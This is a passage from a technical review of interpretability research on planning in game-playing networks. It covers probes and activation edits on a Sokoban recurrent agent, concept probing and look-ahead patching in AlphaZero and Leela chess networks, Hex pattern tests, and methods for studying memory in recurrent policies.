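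They then had to guess what form a plan would take. A move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so they expected the network to store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

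Both labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

A 1x1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 activations at that position and has only 160 weights. A 3x3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding positions. The researchers trained both kinds on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the observation itself. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five labels, so the very common label "never" does not dominate.

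| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, 1x1 probe | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3x3 probe | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, 1x1 probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3x3 probe | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 baseline is very weak because a single square of the observation shows only what is on it. The 3x3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Widening the patch helped the baseline much more than it helped the probes on the network, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square. An untrained DRC would be a stricter baseline, since its filters also mix information from neighbouring squares. The researchers came close to this by retraining the probes on copies of the agent saved during training, and the scores rose as the agent learned.

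They also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for the action n steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they could read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

### How the decoded plan changes

Drawing the probes' predictions on the board shows the decoded plan at each tick. In levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In some levels the first route was impassable, and the arrows later shifted to a longer one. These examples, which the researchers chose as illustrations, are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, the second condition in the definition. When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level to open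 a shorter route, the decoded plan switched to it in only three of their five examples.

They measured improvement more systematically by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes in every layer got better at predicting its later behaviour. This fits iterative planning, but a recurrent network would probably show some improvement at the start of an episode whatever it was computing.

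Another, more specific test used levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the decoded plans, a path grew back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance. This is good evidence that the plan spreads across the board over time, but weaker evidence that the network compares alternatives, because any computation that passes information from square to square would take longer in a longer corridor.

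### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the plan influences behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. The routes are the agent's own paths to the boxes in Agent-Shortcut levels, and one box's paths to a target in Box-Shortcut levels.

A trained probe has a vector of 32 weights, w, for each label. The researchers added these vectors to the network's memory, g, at chosen squares (g ← g + w). At every step, they added the "never" vector at the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had moved that way. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

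| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, in percentage points, over five sets of random vectors. In the Agent-Shortcut levels they are so large that the averages don't represent a typical set. For example, if one set worked in 95% of levels and the other four in 11%, the average would be 27.8% and the standard deviation about 38, almost exactly the layer 3 result. Some random vectors may therefore redirect the agent nearly as well as those from the trained probes. The trained probes do much better on average, but five random sets are too few to show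 how often a random vector would match them. The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

The agent may also take the detour partly because the short route seems closed, which leaves only one other route in a two-route level. When the researchers wrote only the direction, without the "never" vectors, success fell in both kinds of level, but by much more in the Agent-Shortcut ones. They concluded that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. The near-perfect Agent-Shortcut scores are therefore better evidence for the meaning of "never" than for that of the four directions.

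The 200 levels of each type are also less varied than their number suggests, because Bush and colleagues designed 25 and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection. Using all eight tests all four directions, which the network handles with different weights. But if a layout is unusually easy to redirect, all eight versions probably are too. A success rate of 80.6% would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 independent levels, and 7.9 with 25. Most of the differences in the table are large even compared with the higher error, but all the levels come from one set of hand-made designs, and the experiment used one trained agent.

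Bush and colleagues also tested whether the edits work by disrupting the agent. They made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. Writing an arrow into the corridor entrance, as if the agent had already extended its plan back that far, let it solve many of them. Disrupting a network rarely helps it solve a puzzle, so this is stronger evidence that the vectors carry the intended meaning. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, writing the agent's direction worked very well, but writing the box's direction did no better than random vectors.

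### Fifty steps ahead, and pacing

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports similar experiments on a separately trained DRC(3,3) and shares one author with the first study. The experiments used ordinary levels from the hardest standard set. A probe for box directions identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, although the study excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

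Edits were less reliable on these levels. The researchers changed the stored direction at a box's square and checked whether the box then moved that way. It did in 49.3% of cases, or in 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. When they edited the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the success rates in the Agent-Shortcut levels, probably because Bush and colleagues rewrote a whole route, while this study changed one square and left the rest of the plan intact. When the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

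The same study explains an odd habit. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs it a little reward. The researchers suggest that this pacing gives the network time to finish its plan, and they have several kinds of evidence:

- Most of the 13,702 cycles they recorded began in the first five steps of a level.
- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
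- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- Agents trained with an option to wait, at a lower cost than moving, waited more as waiting became cheaper, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

The study also found that the decoded plan's score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at matching times outside them. But plans at the start of a cycle were worse (51% compared with 68%), so they had more room to improve. The replacement experiment is more convincing because it shows that extra computation can replace the walking. It doesn't show whether some part of the network detects an unfinished plan or whether the agent wanders because no stored move is yet strong enough to direct it.

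These researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the thinking time the agent needed did not match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, did on the same levels.

### Path channels and the kernels between them

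In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers then traced the plan to individual channels and weights. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and found that they could read many of them without a probe. For instance, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They labelled 20 channels as box movement, 10 as agent movement and 29 as combinations of directions, which together make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 include channels for targets and for the next action, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

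Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later ones, so the network can store two different moves for the same square. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, a long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed.

The plan grows through kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. Forward kernels extend a path away from a box, and backward kernels extend one away from a target. An invented level shows how the two kinds work together. A box stands on square A, with squares B and C to its right and a wall to the right of C. Square D is below C, and a target is below D. The solution is to push the box right from A and B, then down from C and D.

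1. The encoder, which processes each frame before the ConvLSTM layers, responds to the box by activating "right" at A. It responds to the target by activating "down" at D, because a push down from D puts a box on the target.
2. A forward kernel copies "right" from A to B, while a backward kernel copies "down" from D to C.
3. The two pieces now connect, because a box pushed right from B lands on C, where "down" is active.
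4. The forward kernel also starts to copy "right" from B to C, but a box can't move right from there. The network's response to the wall makes "right" at C negative.
5. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so "down" at C suppresses any activity left in "right".

The negative value at C also spreads backwards. Suppose that an active move has the value 1 and a blocked move −1, and that kernels pass on 0.8 of a value in a straight line and 0.4 around a turn. The input to "right" at B is then

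0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

where the terms come from "right" at A, "right" at C and "down" at C. The total is positive, so the move survives. If a wall blocked the way down from C as well, the last term would be −0.4 and the total would be −0.4. "Right" at B would become negative and would weaken "right" at A in the same way. The dead end thus disappears from its far end back towards the box, and another route can take its place.

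The real network has gates and several channels per direction, but its straight kernels also have larger weights than its turning ones, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Once a box has a path, the agent-movement channels copy it, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push the box. Four more channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole grid, and the final layers use it to choose the action.

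### Which parts interventions support

There is strong evidence that the path channels hold the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that selected channels had stored from earlier steps, then let the network recompute those channels from the current frame. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The experiment tested whether the network needs the path channels, using a control group of equal size. This kind of edit also keeps activations closer to their usual range than setting them to zero would.

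The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, counting a success if any alternative worked. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using earlier probes, though the error margins overlap. For the agent-movement channels the improvement was larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the earlier probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels that hold the next action succeeded in 99% of cases or more, which is unsurprising because those channels are so close to the output.

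They tested pruning in a large level where a path from the target ran into a wall. When they made the negative values near that wall positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. However, changing a value from negative to positive both removes the signal to prune and adds a signal to extend the path. Setting the value to zero would separate these effects.

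The evidence for competition between directions comes from one level designed to have two equally good routes. Normally one route suppressed the other within a few steps. After the researchers removed the kernels that link the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The evidence for the extension kernels is mainly the pattern of the weights, with some support from a successful prediction. On boards much larger than those in training, the plan's activations faded with distance, so the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15. A larger factor could help on bigger boards, but it was less reliable. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed erratically. This edit changed many weights at once,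 so it doesn't isolate the extension kernels. A more precise test would be to delete only the backward kernels and check that plans then grow only from the boxes.

This is one of the few mechanistic accounts of a trained policy, but it is incomplete. It doesn't explain when the agent leaves one box and turns to another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the chosen plan. Some of the channel labels are also imprecise. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels but only 48.0% for combined channels, not far above the 40.2% for channels they couldn't interpret. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because the method can't represent a plan that the network considered and rejected.

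The account is also relevant to whether the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the path with the strongest activations. But the activations don't seem to track reward, which should be lower for longer routes. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. It seems to select whichever route connects first with a strong activation. In ordinary play that is usually the shortest one, because paths grow by a fixed amount per tick.

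The agent thus evaluates plans in the limited sense that it abandons routes that run into walls. That probably meets the definition Bush and colleagues use. It counts as search in the stricter sense only if the strength of a path can stand in for a predicted value, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it can. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning, but the experiments support this label less firmly than they support the mechanism.

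### Other networks and other games

The basic structure seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds, and most of these networks also showed the pattern of competing directions. They identified the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted future moves. They did not report interventions on these networks, so the causal evidence still comes from the main network.

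Evidence from other agent designs is more limited. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in DRC agents with one tick and with nine, and in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also found a plan in a ResNet, and editing that plan affected the network's actions, but the study's other main findings did not carry over. Pacing, for example, could not help a ResNet, which keeps no information from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues also have preliminary results from probes in another game, Mini PacMan. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

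Sokoban suits these methods unusually well. Every square of the board has its own place in the network's memory, and boxes and targets are obvious starting points for extending a path. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, tests the approach on pairs of agents. In a small grid world, two agents each had to reach a private goal through one of three corridors without colliding. A probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor at chance level at the start (F1 of 0.344) and much better by step five (0.903). By then, however, the other agent's position may have revealed its choice, and checking this would require a probe on the observation.

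Adding the probe's vector to the first agent's memory slightly changed its next action but not its longer-term behaviour. The vector had a larger effect than a random vector in only one of the three corridors. The author thinks the probe found a direction that the policy doesn't use. The policy may also make little use of the other agent's goal. The two agents shared one set of weights, so the probe might also reflect what the network computes about its own goals.

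Two earlier attempts at harder tasks failed. On ordinary Sokoban levels, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner. In the cooking game Overcooked, the available agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers before their recurrent layer, so no part of the memory corresponded to a location in the kitchen. Adding a vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author could not tell why.

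In a follow-up, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban agent and the original research question to Station, an environment in which six language-model agents without web access run experiments and write papers for one another. Du and Chung had divided the 2025 study's findings into 11 claims, and Station's reports recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The language-model agents did well at finding representations of future moves but less well at explaining how plans form or at changing them, and they missed that plans grow from both boxes and targets.

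This is useful evidence that the main probing results don't depend on one team's choices, but it isn't an independent replication. Station's agents received a trained network instead of training new ones, and Chung is an author of both papers. A language model scored the reports by whether they stated and supported the original claims, not by whether the effects were the same size. One of the original study's authors scored six reports without knowing which system wrote them, and agreed with 64 of the 66 automatic judgments. The agents' language models are newer than the 2025 paper and may have seen it in training. Memory alone would not explain the result, since another automated system using the same models recovered less than 20% of the claims. A full replication would train new agents, repeat the route experiments on newly designed levels, and use many more than five sets of random vectors.

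## Testing for concepts and look-ahead inside chess and Hex networks

The Sokoban agent had no built-in search procedure, so any planning had to happen inside its network. Chess programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero do have one, called Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a neural network to guide its exploration of possible lines of play before each move. The network also plays well without the search, by choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Researchers have asked what chess knowledge such a network contains and whether it has learned to look ahead on its own.

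### Networks trained to imitate a search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. The search gives more visits to moves with a high p and to moves that lead to positions with a high v. In the version that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, it runs 800 simulations per move. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π(a), which is usually better than the first. The program plays games against itself using π, then trains the network to reduce

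−Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with the error in v as a prediction of who won. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets.

This is reinforcement learning because the program improves through the results of its own games, with no human examples. The network is a policy in the usual sense, but training makes it copy the search's preferences, whereas the PPO agents in CoinRun learn by making an action more probable when it turned out well. Training therefore favours anything inside the network that predicts what the search would find.

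Leela follows the same scheme, but the Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) was trained by supervised learning to copy the search results of an earlier model, which was a reinforcement learner. The network did not generate its own training games.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as anything a program can compute from a position. They took many of their concepts, such as material, king safety and mobility, from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They wrote another 116 themselves, covering things like pins and forks. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to the 16,384 activations in each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points in training, by minimizing

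(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ |w_i|

where z is a block's activations and c is the concept's value. (The full formula also penalizes b.) The penalty sets most weights to zero, so each probe relies on a small share of the activations. The positions came from human games.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes from about the tenth block onwards predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. The R² was very low early in training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the later result. The researchers also probed the raw input to see what the network adds. They tried to predict random numbers too, but this only checks for overfitting, much as shuffled labels do.

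Some concepts, including threats and the difference in piece counts, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read later. Later blocks may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A study of only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

The researchers predicted the network's value estimate from six concept scores and tracked each score's weight in the prediction through training to find out when the concepts begin to matter. Material began to matter first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps. Control of space came late and had little weight. The network adopted standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Because the concept scores came from the board rather than the activations, this order describes what the network's output depends on, not how the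 network computes it.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, provided a check by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the next version improved mainly in king safety. A second training run gave similar probing results.

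McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. They considered changing the activations that a probe reads, but worried that this would push the network into states it never normally reaches. Changing the board is also difficult, because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

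### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They searched for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are a layer's activations on the preferred and rejected lines.

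They then filtered the vectors in two steps. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero, which mostly chose different moves on the concept's positions, could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

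Four grandmasters each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. On those counts, the players together went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. That is a sizeable improvement, but there was no control group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues did use the right control in their test on earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved less when taught with random positions from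 AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way.

The results support the claim that the vectors pick out positions whose solutions have something learnable in common. They do not show that AlphaZero uses these vectors to choose its moves. Schut and colleagues tested that question on human-labelled strategic concepts, by changing the activations to

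(1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

With this edit, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that require the concept, and the vectors that had done best on held-out positions helped most. However, the best value of β was 0.01, so the edit shrinks the original activations by a fraction α and adds a vector only a hundredth as long as the part it removes. Shrinking alone might change the chosen moves, so this test needs a control that shrinks the activations without adding the vector.

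### Reading a pattern and using it in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine such patterns in an AlphaZero agent that plays on a 9 by 9 board. They tested whether a probe could read each pattern and whether the agent could use it.

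They trained linear probes on 2,500 boards for each pattern. The boards without the pattern had the same kinds of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by a fixed rule before giving it to the network. The rearrangement preserves the information but destroys the geometry that matters in Hex, so the drop in probe accuracy shows how well the network's encoding suits real positions.

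The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern, on each of which the agent had to respond correctly or lose. In a bridge test, the bridge is the last link in Black's chain. White fills one of the bridge's two cells and threatens to win, so Black has to fill the other.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect. Probes detected patterns best in the final layers when completing them would win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when completing them would only help later. The agent began to pass the behavioural tests using search before the policy network could pass them alone, which is expected because the network learns by copying the search.

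Passing both kinds of test is better evidence than passing one, but the network might still choose the right cell without using the information that the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which the probe fails, and they did not change any activations. They also point out that an agent could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by blocking whichever chain is about to win.

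### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues intervened on the activations of Leela's network to test whether it looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In each layer, every square of the board has its own list of 768 activations. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much one receives from the other. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square.

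Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if

- a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
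- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

Patching also requires a second version of each position, in which the winning move no longer works. The researchers wanted the two versions to differ in a way that matters for subtle reasons. They tried adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece, which gave a few hundred candidates per puzzle. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's assessment of that move. They discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often create a different strong move. From the rest, they chose the change that least affected the small network's move probabilities.

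### One puzzle from position to patch

In the main example, White's first move is a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The third move, White's rook from d4 to h4, is checkmate. The altered version differs at h6. That square is on the same file as h4, so what is on it could plausibly decide whether the rook's move is checkmate.

The researchers patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the knight move, log(p / (1 − p)).

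In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although the inputs are identical there. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. Information about the change at h6 therefore seems to pass through h4, where the rook would land two moves later, before it affects the choice of the knight move.

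The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the two targets averaged only 0.55.

### How the information reaches the first move

Jenner and colleagues also patched the output of each attention head. Head 12 in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6.

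Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. It had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The result is very specific, since the network has about 1.5 million such weights, but it leaves most puzzles unexplained because the effect was smaller in nearly 90% of them.

Other heads mostly link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that these heads help work out what a piece would do after the third move. For a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked everything the rook heads carry from h4 to other squares, except the square the rook came from. This kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continues past the third move. Doing the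 same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It scores each square y by

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t

where h_y is the activations at y, h_t is the activations at the first move's target square, and training sets the matrices U and V. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. A probe on the small network would be a stricter baseline, because it would show how much of the answer is available without whatever allows Leela to solve these puzzles.

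The patches and cuts test whether the parts of the network they disrupt are necessary for its choice of move. A directed intervention would write a different follow-up move into the network, much as researchers wrote plans into the Sokoban agent, and test whether the network then prefers the first move that prepares for that follow-up.

### What selecting puzzles does to the claim

The selection doesn't make the result circular, because none of the filters uses the third move's target square, and Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at puzzles, not at patching results. But the puzzles were unusual to begin with, and the researchers kept one in 40. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

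A puzzle that the small network fails to solve may not require look-ahead either. Leela's network has about 280 times as many parameters and could solve it by having learned more patterns. The filter makes look-ahead more likely to be useful, but evidence that Leela's network looks ahead has to come from the interventions.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. In the other 17% of selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and for L12H12 the single weight mattered less than the other 4,095 together, reversing the earlier comparison. The account of this head therefore applies mainly to lines in which the opponent takes the piece that just moved.

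A study of ordinary positions could sample them from games, use a strong engine to find the best line, and report how often the third move's square matters more than other squares. Its signal would be weaker, because many positions allow several reasonable replies and so have no single line to test for.

### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. In the set labelled 112, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, while in the set labelled 123, all three land on different squares.

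The results varied greatly between sets. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in set 11223, where the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, but almost none in set 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's last move. Head L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, and head L12H17 mattered more in the rest. For the seventh move, the patching effect was small and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of what the network represents.

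These tests follow only the best line. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz looked for such comparison in positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both led to their own clear lines. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move.

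This suggests that the network represents both lines and that each supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The final softmax makes the move probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability even if the two lines never interact inside the network.

By the stricter definition used for the Sokoban agent, search also requires predicting how good each line's outcome is and choosing the best. To test for that, researchers could change the piece a line wins, for example from a rook to a knight, while keeping its moves the same. If the network searches in this sense, activations on the later squares should change with the value. Cruz acknowledges that the present evidence can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, so "look-ahead" fits the results better than "search".

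### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same Leela network gets wrong. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the output. In many cases, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not.

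The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles that the network failed to solve, using filters like those of the original study. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles because an intermediate layer might find the right move by luck. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead mechanism was therefore present and supported the right move, but the network still gave another move a higher probability.

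The training objective does not explain the error. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a network that matched its training target would have solved them. The full engine also finds the right moves if it searches long enough.

One proposed explanation is that the network has learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, so the network often switches moves very late.

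To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that the network's moves did less to reduce the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the results for random vectors.

The steering result shows that a preference for safety can affect these choices, but it is weaker evidence that this preference overrode the look-ahead. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves should help regardless of what caused the original mistake. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct answer to override. The rate for forgotten puzzles in that set was higher, at 62.4%, which favours the researchers' explanation. A more direct test would remove the part of the last feed-forward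 step that favours safe moves, then check that the network plays the correct move in forgotten puzzles and still plays sound quiet moves elsewhere. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

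## Studying memory in recurrent policies

A chess position contains almost everything a network needs to choose a move, but an agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to remember what it saw earlier. A recurrent policy stores this information in its hidden state. Probes and interventions can also be applied to hidden states, but the results are harder to interpret.

A recurrent policy's hidden state h_t combines information from the current frame x_t and earlier frames. If a probe on h_t detects that a door is open while the door is on screen, this isn't evidence of memory, because the information could come from x_t. A better test is to probe h_t after the door has gone out of view, or to compare the hidden states produced by two histories that end in the same frame.

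An edit to a memory unit also persists, for a time that depends on how quickly the unit decays. Suppose a unit follows h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + x_t. If a researcher adds 1 to it, 0.35 remains after ten steps and 0.12 after 20. With a factor of 0.5, less than 0.001 would remain after ten steps. An edit may therefore fail because it decays quickly, even if the network uses the unit. Repeating the edit at every step, as in the Sokoban experiments, avoids this but also overrides updates that the network would normally make.

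An agent can even store information outside its network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a recurrent CoinRun agent, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light changes the activity of the agent's visual units, although no connection in the network runs from its actions to its vision. Similarly, an agent could record that it has found a key by walking on the left side of a corridor. Resetting the hidden state would not erase this record. The draft's solution is to train another network to simulate the game, so that gradients can pass backwards through both the agent and its surroundings. Any explanation found this way depends on the simulator's accuracy.

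### Turning a hidden state into a finite machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replaced the continuous hidden state with a short list of discrete states. The result is a Moore machine, in which every state has an action attached and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and observation. Their procedure has six steps:

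1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states, along with the features that its convolutional layers extract from each frame.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. Each compresses its input x into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then rebuilds it: b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).
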